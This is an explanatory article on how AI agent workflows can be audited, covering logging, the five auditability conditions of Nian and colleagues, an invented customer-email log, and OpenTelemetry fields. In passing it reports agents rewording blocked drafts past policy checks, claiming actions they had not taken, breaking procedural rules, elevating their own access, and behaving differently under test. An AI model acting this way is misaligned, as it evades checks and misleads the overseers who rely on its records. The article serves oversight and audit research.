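# How AI agent workflows can be audited by the public and by professionals

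## What an AI agent workflow is and what makes it opaque

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it choose and carry out actions with tools, over many steps, towards a goal. As an agent, a chat model can search a database, edit files, send an email or make a payment. An agent workflow is the chain of steps by which one or more agents complete a task, including failed attempts, approvals from people and handoffs between agents. Businesses use these workflows to write software, process documents and answer customers, and individuals use them to manage their calendars and inboxes. Hardly anyone follows the steps as they happen, so judging an agent's work later depends on what evidence the workflow left and who can read it.

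### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The software that runs this loop is called the harness. When the model writes a request to look up a customer, the harness performs the lookup and adds the result to the text the model receives next. Each such action, for example a database query, a payment or an email, is called a tool call. The harness can also pause at chosen points until a person approves the next action.

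*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) puts the loop in symbols. At step k the model receives a context C_k, which holds all the earlier messages. It generates a response G_k, which may contain reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls, and the environment returns a result R_k. A run of K steps is then one long text:

C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

The sign ⊕ joins texts end to end, and C₁ contains the standing instructions and the user's request. The formula fits programs that only add to the context. Since each response depends on everything before it, a sentence on a web page opened at step 3 can change what the agent does at step 40.

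A transcript is a saved copy of one agent's run. It often includes the model's chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working out what to do. A record is any evidence of a workflow that someone kept, and a log is a record that software writes automatically as events occur.

Agents can also delegate. One agent writes instructions for another, which works through its own loop in its own context and sends back a result. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few had deliberately connected agents across their business. Coding tools were the exception, because they already start worker agents that handle parts of a job in parallel. When agents delegate, the planning behind a result is spread across several transcripts, so anyone checking the work needs to read more than one.

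### The customer email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained details the company should have kept private. The complaint raises the questions of what happened, whether the agent's conduct complied with the company's policy, and who or what was responsible.

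An investigator cannot answer these questions from the email alone. The database query may have returned more than the task needed, the outside service may have supplied the sensitive detail, the employee's instructions may have been careless, or a colleague may have approved the draft without reading it. Each possibility has a different culprit but results in the same email. Nian and colleagues add that the agent may first have tried to send a different email, run into a policy check, changed the wording and obtained a person's approval on the second attempt. An investigator who has only the final email cannot tell whether the agent worked around a rule.

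According to the paper, the three questions cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems. Its evidence comes from open-source projects and published tools, and companies may keep better internal records of their commercial systems than outsiders know. But outsiders' uncertainty about those records is part of the problem, and it helps to separate the reasons a workflow can be opaque.

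### Four sources of opacity

**The model's computation.** A language model computes its output from billions of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand, and reading those numbers does not reveal why it produced one sentence rather than another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the internal steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of the field, concludes that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. Finer-grained tools also scale badly. Training one kind on a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the leading models are far larger. Careful researchers have misunderstood even small networks. One team explained how a network had learned a type of algebra problem, a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third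 showed that both had missed part of the mechanism. Some techniques that need less computation have detected hidden behaviour from a model's internal activity, but such techniques give a coarse picture. In the email case, nobody could point to the place in the computation where the sensitive detail got in.

The chain of thought can help with this. Reid and colleagues count it among the best tools available because the model uses the text as working material and, for some tasks, cannot reach the answer without writing certain things down. But they warn that the text may not match the strategy the model acts on. An investigator who found "the customer asked for the full account history" in the agent's reasoning would have a good lead, but not proof.

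A run of four actions is easy to read, but real workflows are often much longer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes an agent that processes a loan application and might make hundreds of calls to other software, across several sub-agents. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that search the web. The average run had 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and three quarters of that was material returned by tools. An auditor would have to find the one decision in the run that made the answer wrong. The researchers write that manual inspection of such traces "could be beyond human capacity". Their best automated method, run with GPT-5.5, found the error, named its cause and proposed an adequate repair in 32% of cases.

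Some of this length comes from the way software stores a run. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, measured 3,973 records of coding agents, which averaged 35,664 lines. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the same set of programming tasks, one harness produced files averaging 144,587 lines and another 2,004, although the longer files contained fewer distinct actions. Jyu and colleagues then built a display that draws a run as a graph of a few dozen points. Five people searched for patterns, such as a command that an agent had repeated at least twenty times. They got 2 of 25 answers right with the plain viewer and 21 of 25 with the graph. The test was very small, everyone used the graph second, and the tasks suited a visual search. Finding a repeated command is also much easier than judging whether an email should have gone out. Even so, a different format may make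 an otherwise unreadable record manageable.

**An agent workflow often spans several organisations.** The company in the example probably did not build its own agent. One firm may have trained the model, another may supply the platform on which the agent runs, and the outside service and the email system have their own owners. An organisation that builds a model or agent is usually called a developer, and one that puts it to use is called a deployer. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March. They concluded that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the decisive event was an earlier tool call or a delegated subtask, and that another party may hold the logs that would show it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents thirty widely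 used agents, found a similar problem in products that let businesses assemble their own agents, where the platform's owner cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. Information is also lost when someone pastes the agent's text into a ticketing system or a report, because the details of how it was produced are usually not copied with it.

Some workflows are opaque because the owner of a good record keeps it secret. The recipient of the email cannot see the company's logs, and the company itself may be unable to see part of its own agent's run. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used OpenAI models to assess 22 human rights cases and paid for an average of between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning per case. OpenAI never releases the raw reasoning. It may supply a short summary, but the summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7%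 of cases, depending on the prompt. Of the thirty products in the index, 23 were fully closed at the product level at the end of 2025. Ten of the thirty showed users a detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without the detailed tool calls.

Outsiders often cannot learn even what an agent is able to do. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "capability opacity" for the lack of any reviewable account of what an agent can access, remember, change or delegate. The paper proposes a structured inventory of those powers, which a company could give to a reviewer without revealing its prompts or confidential documents. The email's recipient could then learn that the agent had access to all customer records and could send emails without approval, but not what it did that day.

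### What better logging could change

Logging would help most with the problem of work being spread across organisations. If every party records its own part of the work under a persistent identifier for the agent and the task, an investigator can combine the records afterwards. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers fine enough to distinguish two running copies of the same agent, so that the actions of one aren't mistaken for those of the other. The remaining obstacle is getting every party to agree to keep these records. A manager can order this within a company, and a contract can require it between companies, but no such arrangement covers an agent that deals with strangers on the open web.

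Saving more text makes the problem of length worse, but software that logs retries, approvals and handoffs as separate events lets a reader go straight to the approval of the email instead of scrolling for it. This reduces the opacity caused by length but doesn't remove it, because someone must still judge the content of what they find.

A log could store every internal number from a model's run, but nobody can yet translate those numbers into reasons. Repeating the run is not a dependable test either, because, as Reid and colleagues note, the same starting state does not always lead to the same outcome. These limits matter less for the three questions about the email, which concern actions and permissions: which records the agent opened, whether policy allowed it to send them, and who had given it that access. They are a problem when someone asks why the agent included the detail and whether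 it will do so again.

Better logging also does not end secrecy, which ends only when an owner decides to disclose or a law or contract requires it. More detailed logs can even strengthen the case for keeping them secret. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent, which must be open to audit because its errors could be catastrophic, but whose audit trail may contain intimate details about patients.

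### Audit, monitoring and explanation

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against a stated standard, ending in a judgement. For the email, the evidence would be the logs, the standard would be the company's rules on customer data, and the judgement would be whether the agent complied. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five conditions, including protection of the record against tampering. Auditing and auditability serve accountability, which means that someone can determine compliance, identify a responsible party and make that party answer. A company can have auditable agents and still lack accountability if it never examines the logs or does not act on what it finds.

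Monitoring means watching a system while it operates, usually in order to step in. A monitor might have stopped the email. It might also have recorded only that an email was sent, without its text or the name of the person who approved it, leaving an auditor little to examine later. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a result, in terms a person can follow. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish explaining a system from auditing it: an auditor can assess a system against a standard even if no one can explain its inner workings, though explanations make the job easier. An explanation can also be fluent but wrong, so an auditor has to check an agent's stated reason for sending the email like any other evidence.

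### Who does the checking

Individual scrutiny is checking by one person, who may be the agent's user or someone affected by its actions. An employee who ran the email agent might be able to open its transcript, while a recipient who suspects a problem has only the email. Even access to the agent's steps does not ensure that a user can check them. Jang and Sundar (2026) point out in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that ChatGPT's agent mode displays its actions step by step, but there are too many steps for users to review, which may make them less inclined to try.

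In collective scrutiny, researchers, journalists, civil society groups and people who report incidents pool what each of them can see. For example, forty people who each received one careless email from an agent may discover, by comparing notes, that it discloses the same field every time. The method is older than agents. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica, which examined a score that US courts used to predict reoffending and found racial bias against defendants of colour.

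In a professional review, someone with recognised training and duties, such as an accountant, a lawyer or an IT auditor, checks the work and is accountable for their judgement. These professionals rely on forms of evidence that agents may not leave. Nirupam Samanta, writing for ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, imagines an agent that raises its own access rights for thirty minutes to finish a job. An auditor would expect a ticket or a manager's approval but finds one log line recording that the permission was "temporarily elevated to complete task". The auditor may also work for the company that runs the agent, whereas a third-party auditor is neither the developer nor the user of the system.

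## The argument that such workflows escape scrutiny

Users, the wider public and professionals each lack something they would need to check an agent's work. A pessimist can combine these gaps into an argument that agent workflows escape scrutiny even where companies keep logs and hire auditors:

1. Holding someone to account for an agent's work requires reconstructing what the agent did.
2. The decisive steps come in the middle of the workflow and do not show in the result.
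3. No individual can follow those steps.
4. The public cannot pool its observations, because each person sees only their own outcome and companies keep the records private.
5. Professionals depend on evidence that comes from the party they examine.

Therefore scrutiny becomes a formality. People go on approving, reviewing and certifying, but their checks rarely catch anything.

Research on agents gives each premise some support, though most of them hold only in part.

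### Does accountability require reconstruction?

Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable unless it can be audited. This is almost true by definition, since nobody can determine compliance or assign responsibility without evidence of what the system did.

Someone harmed by an agent might win compensation without learning which step went wrong. Jenkins and colleagues note that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts treat software, including AI systems, as a product under no-fault liability. A company can then owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody shows that its staff were careless. But the person harmed would still have to show a defect and connect it to the harm, which may take the same records as finding the faulty step, and the company would not learn from the payment what to fix.

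Reconstruction also does not have to be complete. Nian and colleagues ask for the actions that a policy could refer to, such as tool calls, approvals and handoffs, and leave out the model's internal states. For the customer email, that might be a dozen events. The premise is sound if it requires only those events.

### What a check of the result would miss

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The chance of a flawless run is

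0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so about 40% of runs contain at least one error, although the agent is nearly perfect at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general rule. With accuracy p per step, the chance of t correct steps in a row is pᵗ, and it falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy, a flawless run becomes less likely than a flawed one after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that point comes after 693 steps, and a 50-step run is flawless 95% of the time.

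The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by having models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. The 99% figure is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate of today's agents' accuracy.

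Errors also tend to cluster. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a "useful null model" and describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs without errors and concentrates the errors in fewer, very bad runs, which are probably easier to notice.

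Checking only the result of a run can miss errors the agent made along the way. Someone who reads the customer email before it goes out could spot a wrong name or a missing attachment, but could not see that the agent opened two hundred customer records to find one, or that it reworded a blocked draft until the draft got through. If checking results caught half of the flawed runs in the 50-step example, about a quarter of the runs that passed would still contain an error. Some of those errors would be harmless, for instance because the agent had already corrected them.

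Customer-service tests suggest that scoring an agent by its results can miss many violations. In τ-bench, an agent helps simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and the score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by three models that the benchmark had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of them contained a violation, such as misstating the company's policy, claiming an action the agent had not taken or ignoring a customer's stated preference. GPT-5 made these judgements, and the researchers examined 131 cases by hand. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that agents broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on a later version of the test.

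These figures mix serious violations with trivial ones. One common violation in *Willful Disobedience* was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbade but which might not bother anyone. So the tests show that much of the process can't be seen in the results, but they don't show how much of what is hidden matters. The premise is strongest for rules about permission, privacy and honesty, because an agent can break them and still deliver what the user asked for.

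### Individuals, the public and professionals

Agent logs are often too long to read in full. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes runs with thousands of actions and millions of tokens of reasoning. But a reviewer with a specific question doesn't need to read everything. To find out whether a coding agent ever deleted a database, a reviewer can have software flag every possible case and then check the few it finds. Kirgis and colleagues used this method on the airline part of τ-bench. Language models flagged tasks that the benchmark seemed to have graded wrongly, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in half of the 50 tasks.

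One objection is that someone must check the model that does the flagging. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that people can test the flagging model against examples they have labelled. This works for violations that somebody thought to look for. Experiments on human reviewers can measure how well people catch the others.

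Jenkins and colleagues add that to oversee a run, a supervisor needs not only to understand it but also to have the power to intervene, the authority to use that power and a procedure to follow. An employee who reads the transcript the morning after the email went out has none of these three for that email.

The premise about the public is wrong for test runs. Several prominent public rankings of agents have begun to release logs along with scores, and Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs. After finishing their airline analysis, they discovered that another group had already found many of the same errors. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a similar benefit from examining logs across several benchmarks. Some agents had taken shortcuts, and the software around one agent's model had a flaw that was found only after that agent's evaluation was finished.

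But all of those customers were simulated. Companies that run agents for real customers have privacy and trade secrets to protect, and Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to raise the same concerns even about test logs. They suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Without such access, members of the public can compare the results they receive but can't see how those results were produced. The forty people who compared the careless emails they had received, for example, could not find out who had approved them.

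Professional auditors do depend on the company they examine. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits of AI as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results, and that poor documentation and logging hamper auditors generally. But a financial auditor also starts from the client's own books, and then checks them against a bank statement. Agents leave similar evidence outside the company. The email provider may have a record of a message the agent sent, and an outside service may have a record of its query. Spreading a workflow over several organisations makes it harder to reconstruct, but it also makes a false account harder to sustain, since several companies would have to alter their records to match. How independent an auditor can be therefore depends partly on whether they can get those records.

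Testing the agent directly is a weaker safeguard than testing ordinary software. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a demonstration that the company arranges may not resemble the agent's normal work.

The argument also has a logical gap, because the limits on what users, the public and professionals can do separately don't show that they fail together. An auditor can use a recipient's complaint to choose which of ten thousand runs to open, and can demand a log that the recipient will never see. The conclusion would follow only if complaints also led to no investigation, or if the people who received them lacked access to the records.

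### Four objections

**Large human organisations are opaque too.** No bank director or auditor reviews every transaction. Auditors examine controls, which are checks built into the work, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments. Then they test a sample to see whether the controls worked. If 5% of an agent's runs contain a violation, a random sample of 59 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling therefore makes the length and number of workflows much less of an obstacle. An agent's software can also log every tool call, whereas no company could record every conversation among its staff.

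Sampling can miss rare violations. If only one run in a thousand contains a violation, the auditor needs nearly 3,000 runs for the same 95% chance of including one, and must then recognise it. Judging by the vending-machine test, rare disasters are what we should expect from agents. A sample also describes only the system that produced it. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent can diverge from its audited behaviour after an update or a change of tools, and they conclude that one-time certification is insufficient. A company's staff and habits usually change more slowly. The comparison with human organisations still shows that auditors don't have to follow every step, but it doesn't show that their current sampling methods will find agents' worst failures.

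**Auditing outcomes may be enough.** If the customer got the right refund, it may not matter how the agent got there. This is a good objection when every harm would show up in the product and a reliable test of the product exists, because reading the process then adds little. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection for benchmarks and reply that a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave next time. In their airline study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but simulated customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often, a difference that an airline comparing only scores would have missed.

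The outcome test can itself be wrong. The researchers found the 25 faulty tasks by reading the logs. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. And a customer whose agent read private records without permission has been wronged, regardless of the final state of the database.

Developers can already buy or download software that displays an agent's prompts and tool calls. Nian and colleagues respond that this software may omit approvals, the kind of data involved or the identity of whoever made a request, and may not protect the record against later changes. One missing field can defeat an audit. If a rule requires a person to approve each email but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. This criticism applies to current tools, and better ones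 could address it.

Nian and colleagues argue that blocking bad actions doesn't replace an audit, because someone may still need to explain a blocked action, trace an allowed one or find out who overrode the block. One objection is that blocking matters more than reconstructing what happened, since an email that never goes out needs no investigation. Nian and colleagues agree that blocking is valuable and argue that it works well alongside audits. Aegis, a program some of them helped to build, inspects each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It stopped all 48 attacks they tried, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while writing a signed record of each decision.

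That is a small test by the tool's own developers, and it shows that blocking and recording can use the same machinery. It provides less evidence about the customer email. A program can enforce a rule that emails need approval, but Nian and colleagues leave open whether a program could check compliance with a rule against disclosing anything that might identify a customer. Such violations are the most likely to get past a block and need an audit afterwards.

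### Audit as ritual

The pessimist's conclusion has a longer history in the study of accounting. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999), Michael Power of the London School of Economics argued that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits often have unintended and harmful effects on the organisations they cover. In Power's account, an organisation makes itself auditable before an audit by creating control systems and reports that an auditor can examine. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, offers an explanation for why the practice spreads despite its many critics: employees who repeatedly produce an audit trail come to treat its contents as the facts about their performance, and they extend it to new areas without being told to.

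The theory predicts that controls on agents can pass an audit without working. A company could require an employee to approve every email from an agent and log every approval. An auditor would find an approval for every email and conclude that the control worked, even if the employee approved each one after two seconds. More such logging would make the company look better without making anyone read the emails.

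In an article for The Independent in the 1990s, Power wrote that demanding audits were necessary because organisations without strict outside oversight tend towards fraud and waste. He objected that Britain had let a narrow idea of audit displace more public, local and face-to-face forms of accountability. Under that narrow idea, the email's recipient would get a certificate instead of a person who will answer the complaint. The 2019 article goes further and argues that audit trails can do good, because they make a value part of how an organisation works. "Don't open more customer data than you need" is only a slogan until someone records which data the agent opened. Similarly, a log of how long each email was on the screen before approval could expose approvals made in two seconds.

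Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* disputes the theory but acknowledges its extraordinary success for an academic idea about auditing. Power's 2019 article offers a theoretical model and no measurements, so it can explain how audits of agents might become ritual, but not how often they do.

### The questions of fact

Whether the pessimist is right depends on several things that people can find out:

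- Do the records that companies keep include the approvals, retries and handoffs that their rules refer to?
- Could a company change such a record without anyone noticing?
- How many of an agent's errors do reviewers catch, and how much does software help them?
- Which records does the law require companies to keep, and who is entitled to see them?
- Have outsiders who pooled their observations found faults that companies had not disclosed?
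- Can auditors get evidence from anyone other than the company they examine?
- When a reviewer or auditor finds a violation, does anyone have to answer for it?

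## What a record must contain to be auditable

An auditor can check an agent against a rule only if the record contains the facts that the rule refers to. To work out which facts those are, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach and divide it into five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here, s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is what protects the record against alteration. For the customer email, a full verdict might be that the agent sent it (s) on the second attempt, after a policy check blocked the first (c); that sending it complied with the approval rule (ν); that the employee who approved it was responsible (r); and that digitally signed entries support all of this (σ).

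### The five conditions

Each part of the verdict depends on a condition that the record has to meet, and Nian and colleagues give each condition two measures.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for those actions |
| Context | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that appear in the record; total length of the missing phases |
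| Compliance | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsible party | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions that an auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started them; average number of links recovered |
| Integrity | Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify the record |

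As before, an action is relevant if a rule could refer to it. A field is one item of information about an action, such as its time or the recipient of an email. A phase is a series of consecutive steps of the same kind, such as a first attempt, an approval or a retry.

The measures come in pairs because one number can hide a serious gap. A log that records every tool call but omits what the agent asked each tool to do covers every action, yet is almost useless for reconstructing them. If a log covers 90% of phases, the missing phases may contain a single step or a thousand.

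A run counts as auditable, for a given set of rules, if it reaches a chosen threshold on seven of these measures. The other three (the delay, the number of links and the verification time) describe how convenient an audit would be. Nian and colleagues give no method for choosing the thresholds and say the right values depend on each deployment's risks. A company could therefore call a poor log auditable by setting low thresholds.

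They also consider whether the list needs a sixth condition. They treat privacy as a limit on how a company collects evidence, and readability as largely a matter of whether the record has the necessary fields. Their argument on readability is not convincing for long runs, since a file of 35,000 lines can contain every field and still be too long for a person to follow. But it holds for rules that software can check, because software can process a file of that length.

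Few existing designs come close to meeting all five conditions. Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier proposals and tools and found none that met all five. Lifecycle coverage and integrity were the most neglected. One design had strong protection against tampering, but it recorded milestones in a model's life, such as the start of fine-tuning, rather than an agent's tool calls and retries. The comparison relies on what each paper describes, so a product may do better or worse in use.

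### An illustrative log

A small invented log shows how the measures work. Suppose the email agent did five things that the company's rules cover. It queried the customer database, queried an outside service, tried to send an email that a policy check blocked, obtained an employee's approval for a new draft, and sent the new draft. The company's log has three entries:

| Time | Tool | What the agent asked for | What came back |
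|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Customer database | Customer 4417, all fields | (not kept) |
| 09:03 | Outside service | (not kept) | (not kept) |
| 09:07 | Email | Full text, to an outside address | Delivered |

The log contains three of the five actions, or 60%. If an auditor needs all four columns to reconstruct an action, the entries have three, two and four of the four necessary fields, which gives an average of

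(0.75 + 0.50 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.75

So the log keeps 75% of the fields for the three actions it recorded. Across all five actions, including the two it missed, it has 9 of the 20 fields an auditor would want, or 45%.

The run had four phases: gathering information, the first attempt, the approval and the final sending. The log covers only two of them. If each entry also named the agent but not the employee who assigned the task, an auditor could not trace any of the five actions back to that employee.

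Nobody could calculate most of these figures from the log alone, because it doesn't show that two actions are missing. Developers can calculate them in a test, where they know what the agent did. For live runs, an auditor needs a second source, such as the email provider's list of messages, but even that would not show an attempt that the company's own software blocked. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their measure of phases, which can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that software may have to write a marker whenever a phase begins or ends.

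### Complied, violated or cannot be decided

Now suppose the company has three rules:

- The agent may not request all fields of a customer's record at once.
- Emails to outside addresses need an employee's approval.
- The agent may not send customers' names to the outside service.

The 09:02 entry shows that the agent requested all fields, which violated the rule on full records. If the company copies its logs to a searchable store only at midnight, nobody could establish the violation for almost fifteen hours.

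An auditor can use the log to check only one of the three rules. The auditor can't tell from it whether the rule on approvals was followed. The log shows that an email went to an outside address at 09:07, but it has no entry for the approval and no field for an approver's name. The employee did approve the email, but the log would look the same if nobody had. The auditor also can't check the rule on customers' names, because the company did not keep the request to the outside service.

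Nian and colleagues turn this into a general proposition. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a rule. If any field in F is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the result is ⊥, meaning "cannot be decided". The proof is short because it follows from the definition of a necessary field, and the researchers say the result is not deep. In practice, recording more events doesn't help if the new entries lack the same field. The company could log a million runs and keep every database result, and it still couldn't tell which outside emails had an employee's approval.

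One extra field would solve the problem. The agent complied if the field contains the employee's name and a time before 09:07, and violated the rule if it contains "none". The software has to write "none" because an empty field might only mean that the software failed to fill it in.

An audit that counts only violations would find none on the approval rule if the log shows that every email was approved, but also if the log has no field for approval. Readers could tell these cases apart if the company reported the number of undecided cases separately.

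The proposition is a little too strict for rules that combine several requirements. Suppose a rule allows outside emails only with approval and only before 18:00. An email sent at 21:00 violates it, regardless of what the log records about approval. A company can avoid this difficulty by splitting such a rule in two. "Cannot be decided" means cannot be decided from the log alone. The employee may remember approving the email, or a chat message may confirm it, but an auditor who relies on these is using evidence outside the log.

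All of this applies to what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, rules that software can check mechanically. The customer complained that the email disclosed something private, and the log has no field that defines what counts as private. The company could partly address this by labelling certain database fields as private and forbidding the agent to put them in outside emails. Its log would then need to track those labels from the database to the email. Even so, an agent could reveal the same information in its own words.

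Ordinary logs have another gap that matters for this complaint. Nian and colleagues point out that a log shows what each step did but not which earlier results it relied on. Even if the log has every field, an investigator might find the private detail in both the database result and the outside service's reply, and have to infer which one the agent used. The detail could also have come from another customer's case. When one agent serves several users from a shared memory, one user's material can turn up in work for another even without an attack.

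### Evidence from existing tools

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three tests: a scan of agents' code before use, a check on actions during a run, and an attempt to recover information afterwards. Members of the group developed all three tools.

The code scan covered six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. A program called Agent Audit reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

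The researchers argue that code with these security weaknesses is unlikely to produce records that an auditor can trust. An attacker who took over an agent could plausibly corrupt its log, but software can also run a dangerous command and still record it exactly. Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms, since the scanner placed only 134 in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plug-ins, so the other projects may have a much lower rate of false positives. The scan also did not count how many actions, approvals or retries the six projects log, which an auditor needs to know according to the framework.

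Aegis, the program used in the test during a run, checks and records each tool call before it happens. For each call, it records the tool's name, the full request, the output, the time and its own decision, and it records approvals as separate events. With these records, the company could have settled the rule on approvals. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, a run with 50 tool calls would take about 0.4 seconds longer, while a language model usually needs 1 to 30 seconds for a single response.

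The test is good evidence that speed is no reason to do without a detailed record, but it did not measure the cost of storing every request and output or of keeping them confidential. Aegis is also more reliable at identifying the component that made a call than at identifying the chain of people and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues have not yet shown a complete audit, in which someone measures all five conditions on one working system and reaches a verdict that others can check against what happened.

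Implicit execution tracing lets an auditor estimate which agent wrote each passage of a text that has lost its history, for example because an employee pasted it into a report. The method has to be in place while the agents write. It slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a key, and an auditor with the keys can later use these patterns to make the estimate. In the recovery experiments, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent in groups of four to six agents.

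The researchers then made the task harder by removing every agent's identifier. They report attribution of 22% to 24%, against 0% to 4% for the comparison methods. These numbers are hard to interpret. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the figures were simply the share of correct answers, the result would be no better than guessing. The other methods scored below guessing, which suggests that the measure is stricter than a share of correct answers.

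Recovery of this kind could help establish who wrote the sentence containing the private detail, but not whether an employee had approved the email, because its text contains no trace of the approval. The researchers also leave open how well the method would work if someone tried to erase the pattern.

### Who has to build the record

A record that meets all five conditions needs work from several parties. Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 later published guidance on how to divide that work. They ask the agent's developer to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, and to let users inspect what the agent did on their behalf. The deployer should adapt the logging to its circumstances, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software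 that assigns them tasks) has to keep their logs consistent with one another.

Unlike Nian and colleagues, the group in Singapore also asks developers to log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and the influence of information it looked up. This log might show whether the private detail came from the database or the outside service. But logged reasoning offers leads rather than proof, and the case for recording actions and approvals is stronger because the rules refer to those.

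The developer chooses the fields in the record, but the deployer writes the rules. If the developer's software has no field for approvals, the deployer can't add one by changing the settings. A company that wants to enforce a rule on approvals therefore has to list the fields its rules need and check that the product records them before it chooses an agent.

Nian and colleagues propose a short form, the Auditability Card, that would make this check easier. A developer would state which actions and phases the system records, which rules software can check from the record, how far back responsibility can be traced, what protects the record, and what happens when logs are missing. They filled in a partial card for Aegis, noting that Aegis does not cover chains of delegation and has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. The developer writes the card, so a buyer would want to test it,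 for instance by running the agent on a known task and comparing the log with what happened.

### A shared log format

The most prominent attempt at a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data programs produce about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Spans from the same task share an identifier and together form a trace. The project has defined names for the fields that describe language models and agents, so that different companies' software can record the same information under the same names.

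OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in a version that predates the project's reorganisation of this work in June 2026, lists eight fields for a tool call. The operation's name is required, as is the type of error if the call failed, and the tool's name is recommended. The call's arguments and result are optional, and software leaves them out unless someone switches them on. The same applies to the model's instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers. The project explains that this material is often sensitive and large, that storing it is expensive, and that regulations may restrict it. For live systems with large amounts of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

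For the agent itself, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for technical details such as token counts, and for the agent's ID, its version number and the conversation's ID, which help establish which agent acted and in which session. Neither document has a field for a person's approval or for the employee who gave the agent its task, although developers can add their own fields.

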